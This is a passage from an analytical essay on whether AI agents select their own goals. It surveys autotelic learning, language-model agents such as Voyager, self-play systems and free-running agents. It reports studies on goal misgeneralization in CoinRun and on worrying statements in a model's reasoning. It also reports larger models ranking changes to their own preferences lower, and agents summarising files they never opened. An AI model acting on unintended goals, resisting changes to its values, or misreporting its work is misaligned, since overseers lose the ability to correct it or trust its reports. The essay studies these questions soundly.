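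Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it, and so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. In an earlier paper, he considered four theories of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will) and argued that, whichever is true, we should expect such a machine to change its original goal.

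This argument is the more doubtful of the two, though Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. A machine could understand everything philosophers have written about values and still choose its actions by how many paper clips it expects them to produce. Hume would have seen nothing irrational in that. Totschnig must also claim that understanding what would justify a goal moves an agent to drop an unjustified one, which Bostrom's side rejects. This claim looks weakest if values come from the agent's own will, because a machine that examined its will might find only a desire for paper clips.

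The regress is also a problem for Totschnig. If the machine adopts a goal because it recognises a value that supports it, then that value is its standard, and we can ask whether the machine chose it. If the machine discovered the value, it seems to have found out what its end should be, which is not obviously the same as choosing it.

He agrees that the machines of 2020 kept their goals. A self-driving car knew only about roads, so it could never learn anything that would make it question driving. The library's agent is harder to classify. Its language model can discuss prime numbers, libraries and the philosophy of value, but the network stays fixed while the agent works, and only the record grows. The finality argument doesn't fit the agent well either, because nobody specified a single final goal for it to protect.

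### Testing the agent's project

The most likely fixed objective behind the agent's work on the conjecture is being useful to the library, and Schmidtz's account suggests a way to test this. An investigator could tell the agent that the library will close in two days and delete all its files, but that the agent may do as it likes until then. If the agent was working on the conjecture only to be useful to the library, it would then have no reason to continue, so if it did continue, it must have had some other end.

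This other end might still not be to find out whether the conjecture is true. The agent may want to impress whoever reads its log, or it may have a habit of finishing whatever it starts. To test the first possibility, the investigator can convince the agent that nobody will read the log. To test the second, she can assign the same project to the agent in half the runs and let it choose in the other half. Schmidtz observes that people grow into their own choices more readily than into choices others make for them. If the agent holds on just as firmly to projects it didn't choose, we can learn little about choosing from its persistence.

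She could also see what the agent does if someone else settles the conjecture on Thursday. If the agent only wanted to fill the week, it should take up any other project just as readily. If it turns instead to a related question about primes, and does so in most runs, its end may have been to understand the primes, and settling the conjecture may have been part of that.

A sceptic can always suggest one more fixed objective, such as producing whatever text the agent's training made most likely. Schmidtz criticises psychological egoism for a similar move. Egoists hold that people act only for their own benefit, and when someone gives money anonymously, they say she did it for the pleasure of giving. A theory that can explain any action this way predicts nothing. An objective has the same fault if it would have fitted the agent's behaviour equally well had the agent tidied the records, written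 the story or switched itself off. But a definite objective is a serious rival explanation. If training had rewarded the agent for completing mathematical tasks, that would predict both its choice of the conjecture and its persistence after the library closed.

If the project passes every test, the agent is pursuing it as a final end, at least on the behavioural reading. But the agent may still have drifted into the project, as Chang's law student drifted into law. To show that it chose the project, we would need evidence from the moment of selection that it compared the projects and that the considerations in its reasoning affected which one it took up. If its instructions told it to find something worthwhile to do, they could be its reason for choosing a project without being its reason for continuing, just as wanting a career was Kate's reason for choosing one but not for continuing in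 it.

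## How artificial systems come to select goals

To tell whether a system compared several projects before taking one up, we need to know how it selects goals. A programmer may write out every goal in advance, or a language model may make up a goal on the spot. Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody intended.

### Lists and subgoals

The simplest method is to give a program a list of goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys many kinds of learning systems, including some in which each goal on a list has a label and its own reward. An agent in a maze might earn a point for reaching a guitar when its label is "guitar", and for reaching a key when its label is "key". At the start of each attempt, the program picks a label by following an instruction or drawing one at random. The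 agent's policy takes both the label and the surroundings as input, so the agent moves differently in the same maze when the label changes. The designer has fixed the goals, the rewards and the way of picking, much as the programmers of Ackoff's game-playing computer would have done.

Whether an artificial agent selects its own goals can depend on what we count as part of the agent. At the start of each training episode, the program Agent57 picks a number that sets how much the game's own rewards count relative to a bonus for exploring. Its makers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that the number could be treated as one. On their view, if the mechanism that picks the number is part of the agent, Agent57 sets its own goals.

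In hierarchical learning, one policy sets goals for another. Suppose a robot has to get from a bedroom to a kitchen. A high-level policy receives the robot's position and selects a subgoal, such as the bedroom doorway. A low-level policy then moves the wheels and receives a reward for reaching the doorway. When the robot gets there or runs out of time, the high-level policy selects the next subgoal. The high-level policy receives a reward only when the robot reaches the kitchen, so over many attempts it learns which subgoals help the robot get there. Some methods also find possible subgoals, for instance by looking for places that many successful attempts have in common, such as doorways, which the robot can hardly avoid.

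Nobody has to tell this robot to go to the doorway, but the doorway is only a means of reaching the kitchen. If someone knocked a hole in the wall beside the kitchen, a well-trained robot would soon stop going to the doorway. The designer sets the reward for reaching the kitchen and, in most such systems, the range of possible subgoals too. Colas and colleagues don't count hierarchical learning as a case of agents generating their own goals, because people still supply the top-level goal.

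### Autotelic agents

An autotelic agent (from the Greek words for "self" and "end") is a learning agent that generates, selects and practises its own goals. Colas and colleagues define a goal for such an agent as a description paired with a test of success. The description might be the sentence "the red block is on the blue block", or the red block's target coordinates. The test might be a short program that returns 1 if the red block is in the right place and 0 if it isn't.

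This pair isn't a goal in the ordinary sense. A cookbook contains descriptions of cakes and ways to tell whether they are done, but it doesn't have the goal of baking them. Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition that also requires an organism to be committed to its goal. In their agents, the nearest thing to commitment is that the policy takes the description as input, so the agent acts differently when it has a different goal.

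The agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, selects a goal from those it can represent, and acts for a while. It stores a record of what happened and uses the test to give itself a reward. It then adjusts its policy to do better at this goal in future. More advanced agents also adjust their descriptions, their tests and their rule for selecting goals.

Many of these agents also learn from failures by relabeling them as successes at a different goal. If a robot arm tries to put a block in a bowl but drops it on a plate, the program can record the attempt as a success at putting the block on the plate. This is an efficient way to learn, since every attempt becomes an example of how to achieve some goal. But it means that the goal in the training record may not be the one the agent was pursuing, so an investigator has to check which goal it selected before it moved.

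Systems called "autotelic" differ greatly in how much they leave to the designer. Colas and colleagues apply the term to any agent that selects its own goals, even if an engineer has supplied the descriptions of the goals, the tests for whether they are met and the range to choose from. They find that most systems rely on a range defined by an engineer, such as the positions a block can occupy on a table. Others learn which goals are possible from situations they have already encountered. An agent called IMAGINE goes a little further by recombining words from goals it has encountered. For example, if it had encountered "grasp the red cup" and "push the blue box", it could set itself the goal of pushing the red cup without anyone having mentioned that goal.

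### Selection by learning progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals would waste most of its time if it picked them at random, because it would keep practising things it could already do or would never manage. One remedy is to prefer goals of medium difficulty, but this fails when success depends on luck. An agent that predicts coin tosses will be right about half the time, so it will keep choosing that task without ever getting better at it.

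Learning progress avoids this mistake because it measures how much the agent's success rate has changed, not how high it is. Suppose a robot arm has three goals, which are to touch a ball, to stack two blocks and to throw the ball into a cup. Over its last few hundred attempts, its success rate at touching the ball stayed at 0.95. Its success rate at stacking rose from 0.30 to 0.50, and its success rate at throwing rose from 0.00 to 0.05. A common rule is

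probability of selecting a goal = change in its success rate ÷ sum of the changes for all goals

The changes are 0, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to 0.25. The arm will therefore spend none of its attempts on touching the ball, 80 per cent on stacking and 20 per cent on throwing.

These preferences move as the arm learns. Its success rates might develop as follows, with the resulting share of attempts in brackets:

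| Stage | Touching the ball | Stacking the blocks | Throwing the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 to 0.95 (0%) | 0.30 to 0.50 (80%) | 0.00 to 0.05 (20%) |
| Middle | 0.95 to 0.95 (0%) | 0.85 to 0.90 (25%) | 0.30 to 0.45 (75%) |
| Late | 0.95 to 0.80 (75%) | 0.90 to 0.90 (0%) | 0.70 to 0.75 (25%) |

By the middle stage, the arm has nearly mastered stacking and turns mostly to throwing. By the late stage, it has become worse at touching the ball, perhaps because learning to throw has disrupted the movements it used before. The rule counts declines as well as improvements, so the arm returns to touching the ball, a goal it had dropped. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in a simulated robot, which moved on to harder goals in turn and returned to goals it was forgetting. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) still describes the method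 as giving priority to the goals on which performance has improved or deteriorated most.

In the early stage, the arm selects stacking over throwing because it is getting better at stacking, and it would stop favoring stacking if it were given the skill. This isn't a preference by Ackoff's measure, which is based on how often a system would produce each outcome if it were certain to succeed. If the arm were certain to succeed at all three goals, its success rates would stay at 1. Every change would be zero, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the arm would have no preference.

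That suggests stacking is only a means to making progress. But the rule for selecting a goal is separate from the reward for pursuing it. Once the arm has selected stacking, its reward for that attempt depends only on whether the blocks end up stacked. In this respect the arm resembles Kate, the surgeon, but she stays devoted to surgery after her search for a career is over, and the arm drops stacking once it stops improving.

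A designer can also change which goals the arm prefers by changing its selection rule, which the arm cannot choose. One variant multiplies each goal's progress by the arm's current failure rate at that goal, so that weak skills get more attention. In the early stage, this gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for stacking and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for throwing. With the same history, the shares become about 68 per cent for stacking and 32 per cent for throwing, instead of 80 and 20.

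People may also follow something like this rule. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which people were free to explore different learning activities and used their own sense of progress to decide what to work on. We would still say those people had goals of their own, so an agent's use of the rule can't by itself show that its goals belong to someone else. The difference, if there is one, must lie in where the rule came from or in whether the agent could ever set it aside, as a person can by deciding that chess is a waste of time while still improving at it.

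### Language-model agents that propose tasks

A language model can generate goals in words, so nobody needs to list them in advance. In an early example, *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and make tools but have no set way to win.

The program sent GPT-4 a description of the player's situation, including its position, health, possessions and nearby objects, and a list of the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 replied with the next task. In a desert, for example, it might propose collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron. GPT-4 then wrote code to carry out the task, and the program ran the code and reported any errors. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the program saved the code for later use and requested a new task. If the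 task still hadn't succeeded after four rounds, the program requested a different one.

The tasks worked well as a curriculum. Within 160 rounds *Voyager* found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents that Wang and colleagues tested. But the researchers had written the overall goal into the prompt. They called it "my ultimate goal" and instructed GPT-4 to "discover as many diverse things as possible" while avoiding tasks that were still too hard. Collecting cactus was a means to discovery, and GPT-4 had no opportunity to replace discovery with another goal, such as building a pleasant house.

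Wang and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to zero for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to encourage variety. Even at 0.1, the model would usually propose much the same task if the game returned to exactly the same state. *Voyager*'s behavior varied mainly because its situation and its list of past tasks changed.

Later agents had less specific instructions. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, read and write files, and told it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't supplied one. The model read its notes from earlier runs, wrote down a task, tried to carry it out with code, and stored a summary. It carried out its own tasks very well but had trouble choosing them. It explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and if it didn't record that it had finished a task,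 it often proposed the same one again.

Left alone for several runs, the model chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these tasks are common in the text used to train such models. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on different text. If it's right, the training text largely fixed the selection rule, rather than the agent's designer. They also concede that every agent of this kind works within limits set by its prompt and its program, so at most it appears to choose its own goals.

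Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the step that asks for a task. They connected coding assistants, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. The program sent the word "Begin" and then prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the model's working record but kept the files the model had written. A goal could therefore continue into the next hour only if the model had written it down or thought of it again.

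Nobody wrote a rule for this agent to select goals or a test of success. The agent had a trained network, its own notes, six commands for moving and handling objects, and, in the main runs, a file that described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The file didn't specify a goal, but it made some goals much more likely than others. For example, an agent described as easily bored would probably not spend thirty hours counting blocks. Cloos and colleagues therefore also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, which is a better test of what comes from the network.

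Other researchers have kept an explicit selection rule and used the language model to apply it. Learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals, because the agent would have to attempt each one repeatedly. Gaven and colleagues gave a small model 25,000 goals in a text-based world where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. About 80 per cent of the goals were impossible because something essential was missing, such as the water needed to grow a plant. Their method, MAGELLAN, predicts the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, so an attempt at one goal also updates its predictions for similar ones. It measures progress as the difference between its current prediction and that of an earlier version of itself.

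The agent then selects some goals at random and the rest in proportion to progress. The random share starts at 100 per cent and falls to 20. With a 20 per cent random share, the robot arm in its early stage would still spend about 7 per cent of its attempts on touching the ball. Without these random attempts, an agent that has made no recent progress on anything would have no way to find out what it could learn next. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN's agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of possible goal. Neither an agent that drew its goals uniformly at random nor one that tracked progress separately for each goal reached this level in every category. Another agent, which used groups of goals drawn up by experts, learned faster.

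Although Gaven and colleagues call their agent autotelic, they supplied all 25,000 of its goals and fixed the rule for choosing among them. The agent became better at estimating which goals it could learn from. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gets such estimates from a language model before any practice. The prompt asks when training on each of a set of goals in the game Craftax is likely to produce measurable progress, and an algorithm uses the answers to plan the training. The model makes the estimates, but the prompt sets progress as the criterion.

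### Systems that set their own training problems

*Voyager*'s language model stayed the same while the agent worked, but other systems train their model on the tasks they set. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles, as a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Each problem concerns a short computer program. The solver must predict the program's output for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

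The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. An ordinary Python interpreter runs what it writes, rejects anything that doesn't work, and supplies the correct answer. The solver then tries the problem several times and earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, *s*:

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or exactly 1

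If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875. The reward is 0.5 for four successes, 0.125 for seven, and zero for none or all eight. Training then adjusts the model in both roles, so the next round has a slightly different proposer and solver.

The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver doesn't fail completely, although they explain that the reward is highest for problems of moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts brings a higher reward than four. The formula also measures difficulty at one moment rather than change over time, although they say that the model learns to propose tasks that maximise its own learning progress. If the proposer wrote a program that scrambled numbers so thoroughly that the solver could only guess which of eight outputs was right, one lucky guess in eight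 would bring a reward of 0.875 even if the solver learned nothing from it, as in the coin-tossing problem.

Still, the method worked. The trained models did better on average at mathematics and coding than models trained in a similar way on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected. One version improved its average mathematics score by 15.2 points although all its practice problems were about code. (The "zero" in the name applies only to this stage of training, since the underlying models had already learned from human text.)

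The many successors to *Absolute Zero* show how much the designer still decides. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes three things that determine what such a system learns: the proposer's objective, the solver's objective and a gate that controls which problems enter the training pool. Designers have experimented with all three. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the gate admits only problems that the solver solves sometimes but not always, and training uses four new problems for every old one. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes the proposer's reward to depend on where a problem moves the solver.

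*SPADE* (2026) compares several other versions. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one to set challenges and one to solve them, and stops improving after a few rounds. In Self-Questioning Language Models, a person supplies only a topic, and the proposer earns its reward when some but not all of the solver's answers match the majority answer. The person still chooses the topic, and the programmer decides what makes a question good.

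It's also hard to say whose goals these problems are. The solver doesn't select them, and the proposer selects them only as a means to reward. If we treat the two roles as one system, it resembles a student who writes her own exercises before an exam. She may write them with great ingenuity, but writing them doesn't mean she chose to take the exam.

### Goals that nobody specified

In all the systems described so far, a designer intended the system to select the goals it did, or at least goals of that sort. Training can also produce a goal by accident. The best-known example involves CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end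 of the level.

The agent became skilled at reaching the end of the level, where the coin was. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, where there was no longer a reward. It seemed to have learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

The reward was specified correctly, but it didn't determine which of these two goals the agent would learn. On every training level, an agent that went for the coin and an agent that went for the right-hand end would both have received 10. On a level with the coin on a high ledge in the middle, the first would have received 10 and the second 0, but the agent didn't encounter such levels until after training.

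More varied training makes an agent less likely to learn an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later went for coins anywhere in the level. This supports the explanation, because even modest variation lowers the reward of an agent that ignores the coin.

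The agent dodged enemies and crossed obstacles on new levels, so its behaviour was persistent and plastic in Nagel's sense. This counts against the objection that it had no goal, only a habit of pressing the right-hand button. It is less clear whether its goal was to move right or to reach the end wall, since moving right usually leads to the wall. An investigator could find out by putting a wall in the middle of a level, with open space beyond it.

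This goal is an awkward case for the idea that a machine's purposes are all derived. The designers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and the agent ignored the coin, so its goal isn't the one they gave it. But even if the goal is the agent's own, the agent didn't select it. Training fixed the goal before the agent could select anything, much as natural selection fixed what the sponge larva swims toward.

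Similar accidents could happen in a language model, whose training rewards many kinds of behaviour at once. They would be harder to recognise, because a model can write about a goal it doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues mention that one of their models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced worrying statements in its reasoning, and they call for more work on safety. Such statements are a reason to investigate, but before treating them as evidence of a goal, we would want to see the model give up some reward to bring about what it wrote, as the CoinRun agent gave up the coin.

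### Do agentic systems revise their own goals?

Some writers think that recent systems have gone beyond selecting goals. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, claims that "agentic" systems can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. It calls this capacity synthetic teleology, and says that it doesn't require consciousness. It expresses the idea in an equation:

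next goal = *f*(present goal, situation, discrepancy, constraints)

The discrepancy is the difference between the system's intended outcome and the actual one. The constraints include time limits and safety rules, and *f* is a rule that turns its inputs into a new goal.

The article's example is an agent that sets out to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It finds very few papers in the databases, so it changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a section on finance. According to the article, the agent "has revised its own objective" rather than merely finding better actions.

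The agent has changed what it is trying to write, which a thermostat could never do. But it may have had a further end that stayed the same, such as producing a useful survey for whoever asked, just as Pask's pilot changed ports to land his cargo safely. We could test this by having the client tell the agent that two pages on finance would be fine. If the agent returned to its original topic, the broader survey was only a means of satisfying the client. If it insisted on the broader survey, the claim would look much stronger.

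The equation doesn't describe a purposeful system in Ackoff's sense either. If *f* is an ordinary function, the same goal, situation, discrepancy and constraints always lead to the same next goal, so the state determines what the system pursues. That isn't a serious fault, since people also revise their goals in response to changes. A more serious problem is that nothing in the equation revises *f*, the rule that revises the goals. Adding a second rule to revise *f* would only restart the regress of ends.

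The article also offers little evidence. Its survey-writing agent is an illustration, not an experiment. The article cites *Voyager* as an existing system that works this way, but *Voyager* revised only its tasks, while its overall goal stayed in the prompt. The claim is true if "goals" means the tasks and targets that a system sets along the way, but unproved if the word also covers final ends.

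van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They discuss automated laboratories, which can form a hypothesis, run an experiment to test it and use the result to form the next one. Such a laboratory can carry on for a long time without help, but they don't think this makes it an agent, because people still prescribe what it ends up doing. In their view, an agent's goals must depend on its own history, on what it is able to do and on its surroundings, and its actions must change these in turn. They concluded that the language models of the time didn't qualify, though they thought that adding a memory and other modules might eventually produce a system that did.

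The agents on the island come closer to this standard than a language model alone. All thirteen in the main experiment started with the same network, files and island, but each wrote its own notes, which influenced what it did next. So an agent's history can affect its goals without any change to the network. This makes the goals more individual, but it doesn't show that the agents chose them, because someone can also acquire a goal through accidents of their history.

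### What each mechanism leaves fixed

Many of these systems draw their goals at random, which complicates placing them in Ackoff's classes. As with the cleaning robot's coin, such a system is at most purposive if the observer counts the draw as part of its state, and purposeful otherwise. The table marks these systems "depends on the draw".

| Mechanism | Ackoff's class | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
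| Programmed list | Purposive if an instruction picks the goal; otherwise depends on the draw | The space of goals and the selection rule |
| Subgoals in hierarchical learning | Goal-seeking, since the subgoals are means to one outcome | The training objective and usually the space of subgoals |
| Autotelic agent that follows learning progress | Depends on the draw | The selection rule and usually the space of goals |
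| Language-model agent with instructions to propose tasks | Depends on the draw, which matters little at a temperature near zero | The selection rule, which consists of the prompt and the trained network |
| Language-model agent with no assigned task | Depends on the draw | The trained network and any description of the agent's character, which together serve as the selection rule |
| System that sets its own training problems | Purposive for the solver alone; depends on the draw for proposer and solver together | The training objective and the kinds of problem allowed |
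| Goal that arises by accident in training | Goal-seeking | The training objective during training, and afterwards the goal itself |
| Goal revision by an update rule | Purposive if the rule is an ordinary function | The selection rule, in the form of *f* |

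## What artificial systems do when they are left to choose

When an agent has no assigned task, its actions may still serve a final end that was assigned to it. A night porter may sweep the lobby without being asked, but if he does it only to be a good employee, the sweeping is a means to an end that came with the job.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents, three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agent could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code or change anything in the outside world. Its last response in each cycle became a note to itself, and the program then restarted it with the full record.

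In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, chose to work on ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone", a signal that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked out equations and wrote a program. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the program's steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. In another four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start a later cycle by messaging the operator, but it started that cycle by reading its own notes. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

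What the systems did depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 did something different each time.

Some of this may come from the prompt. Szeider told each agent that it could do what it wanted, but he also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had to choose what to explore. An agent that followed these instructions could hardly spend ten cycles doing nothing. He also told it "You exist in cycles", which encourages an agent to write about its existence. Because he used the same prompt throughout, we can't tell how much it contributed, but it doesn't explain why o3 and Opus responded so differently.

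Grok 4 appeared to change its goal across three runs, although the model, prompt and tools stayed the same and the temperature was zero. But three runs are very few, and the agents had different exchanges with the operator, so conditions were not fully constant. Szeider classes all three of GPT-5's runs as projects, but in one the model designed artifacts and in another it built a system for managing knowledge. Whether GPT-5 kept the same goal depends on how finely we describe goals.

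The ant project is better evidence of persistence, because it lasted until the tenth cycle. But the agent received its whole record at the start of each cycle, and engineers train language models to continue the text they receive. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of all three patterns. That seems right about the philosophy in particular, since people have written a great deal about machines that wonder what they are.

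He also gives a reason not to rely on what agents report about themselves. He had each of the six models continue from the record of every run and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (a human's). For some records, the ratings ranged from 1 to 9 depending on the model.

None of the agents asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the last cycle. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about what they wanted, because they had only a memory and a way to send messages, and ten cycles gave them little time to become dissatisfied.

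### Agents that wait for instructions

Many agents do very little when they are free to choose what to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten models received public-service files and no particular task. The agents read the records in 96.9% of runs, but 80.3% of runs were idle, and the agent produced a document or took up a task of its own in only 18.7%. When the researchers assigned a task, agents produced a document in 86.0% of runs but opened the records in only half of them, so many agents summarised files they hadn't read.

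When the environment contained files, the agent said it needed an instruction in 32.4% of the runs with no assigned task. In a bare environment, it said this in only 1.2% of runs. The files seem to have made the agents behave like office assistants, who expect someone to tell them what the files are for. The agent said that the files should stay as they were in only 0.8% of runs, although a good assistant might decide that it would be wrong to interfere with public records. The agents therefore rarely explained their idleness as a decision.

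*OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran for much longer and talked to people and to each other on Discord, an online chat service. They mostly reacted to messages and seldom started anything themselves. But the software's default prompt contained the sentence "You have no independent goals", and the agents also had a habit of staying silent when idle. After the developers changed the set-up, the agents became more active but still couldn't sustain themselves without an outside allowance.

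Szeider told his agents to choose something, and they did. The agents in *OpenLife* began with an instruction that they had no goals, and showed little sign of any. We can't tell from either result what the same model would do with the opposite prompt, so an experimenter who wants to study the model's own leanings would have to try both prompts.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project by AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI systems can do, offers longer and livelier examples. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent has its own computer and memory files, and that the agents share a group chat. The project began with four agents that ran for two hours a day and grew to 27 that run for eight hours.

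The organisers usually set a goal, such as running a merchandise store, but in some weeks they let the agents choose. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes one such week, in which Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter with eight articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers a week in October 2025 when the agents made generative art, news digests and bots that used material from NASA. They also spent much of their time struggling with supposed computer faults, most of which were their own mistakes.

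In December, the agents again began by documenting faults, until one of the project's creators reminded them that most of these were user error. They then started building dashboards and a procedure for managing their memories. They may have changed their goal for a good reason, since there is no point in documenting faults that don't exist, or they may have been obeying a hint from the person in charge. To find out which, someone would have to give the agents the same information without a person's authority behind it, for example in a log file showing where each click had landed.

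Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the clearest evidence of persistence and variety of means. AI Digest (2025) reports that it spent two and a half days of the December week trying every method it could find to receive a single file before it succeeded. In a free week in February 2026, it spent two days trying to build a simple email tool. According to AI Digest (2026), the command line, the web interface, service accounts and a login system called OAuth each failed in turn. Gemini responded to each failure by trying a different kind of action aimed at the same result, which a marble in a bowl can't do.

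But receiving a file is hardly a final end. Gemini presumably needed the file for some project, and it had a project because the organisers had told it to have one. In December they worded the week's goal as "choose your own goal and pursue it". Like Kate's search for a career, the instruction might explain why an agent took up a project without being its reason for continuing. We can't tell from a single week's record whether it was also the reason for continuing, since the instruction was in force throughout.

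These reports have other limits. A language model wrote some of the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may be inaccurate. The agents also read each other's messages, so complaints from several of them about the same fault aren't independent evidence. And nobody reran a week from the same starting point, so we can't tell from the Village whether an agent would have chosen differently under the same conditions.

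### Choices between outcomes

An agent given a free week makes one choice of project, but researchers can collect thousands of choices by asking a model to compare outcomes in pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes. The outcomes ranged from the trivial, such as "You receive a kayak", to the momentous, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, at a temperature of 1.

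They then tested whether a single ranking could account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

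If a model's answers fit one ranking, they should contain few cycles, in which it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1% of cases for the largest models. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, which is relevant to the structural reading. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

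One finding by Mazeika and colleagues bears on the argument that a rational machine would keep its goals. They added outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later reverse. Larger models tended to rank these outcomes lower, especially when the preference was strong. They point out that this isn't evidence that present models actively resist such changes.

All these choices are between states of the world that the model does nothing to bring about. Ackoff's relative value concerns what a system would produce, and a model that answers "B" doesn't produce a fall in poverty. Similarly, a person can have a real preference between two candidates in a foreign election, but it isn't a purpose if she does nothing to help either of them.

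### Wording, order and indifference

The order of the options sometimes determines the answer. GPT-4o chose "A" whether A was $3,000 and B was a car or the other way round. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They conclude that the model always picks A when it is indifferent between the options but isn't allowed to say so. In support, they show that their rankings fit the data much better if they average the two orders. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version also stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, and changed the phrasing and the labels on the options.

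One way to test whether models are often indifferent is to include indifference as an answer option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they gave a model that option. This is a problem for those findings because, if a stable ranking lay behind the forced answers, the extra option should have turned only the weak preferences into ties.

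Khan and colleagues also put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models at a temperature of zero. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, changed many of the responses. The shifts were often larger than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the typical difference between countries among human respondents. The questions were about opinions, not outcomes like the kayak, so the results don't directly contradict the checks on wording in *Utility Engineering*. But they show that a model's consistency on one set of questions is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

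Another challenge comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which tested seven smaller models on four sets of 50 items and used a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If one ranking with equal random noise on every item explains its choices, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule far too often for chance to explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

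Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them each time it answers. They compare this to an election, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no single voter does. They take it as a sign that models may be plural rather than singular. If so, a model, like a crowd, might have no single purpose.

The evidence for several sets of values is weaker than the evidence for several rankings. It took about four rankings to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers on which isotope has the longer half-life. That question is factual, so the extra rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing. The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They let the noise vary between outcomes, which can break the stricter rule even when there is only one ranking, and they found the fewest cycles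 in models much larger than any Chawla and colleagues tested.

### Preferences that don't motivate

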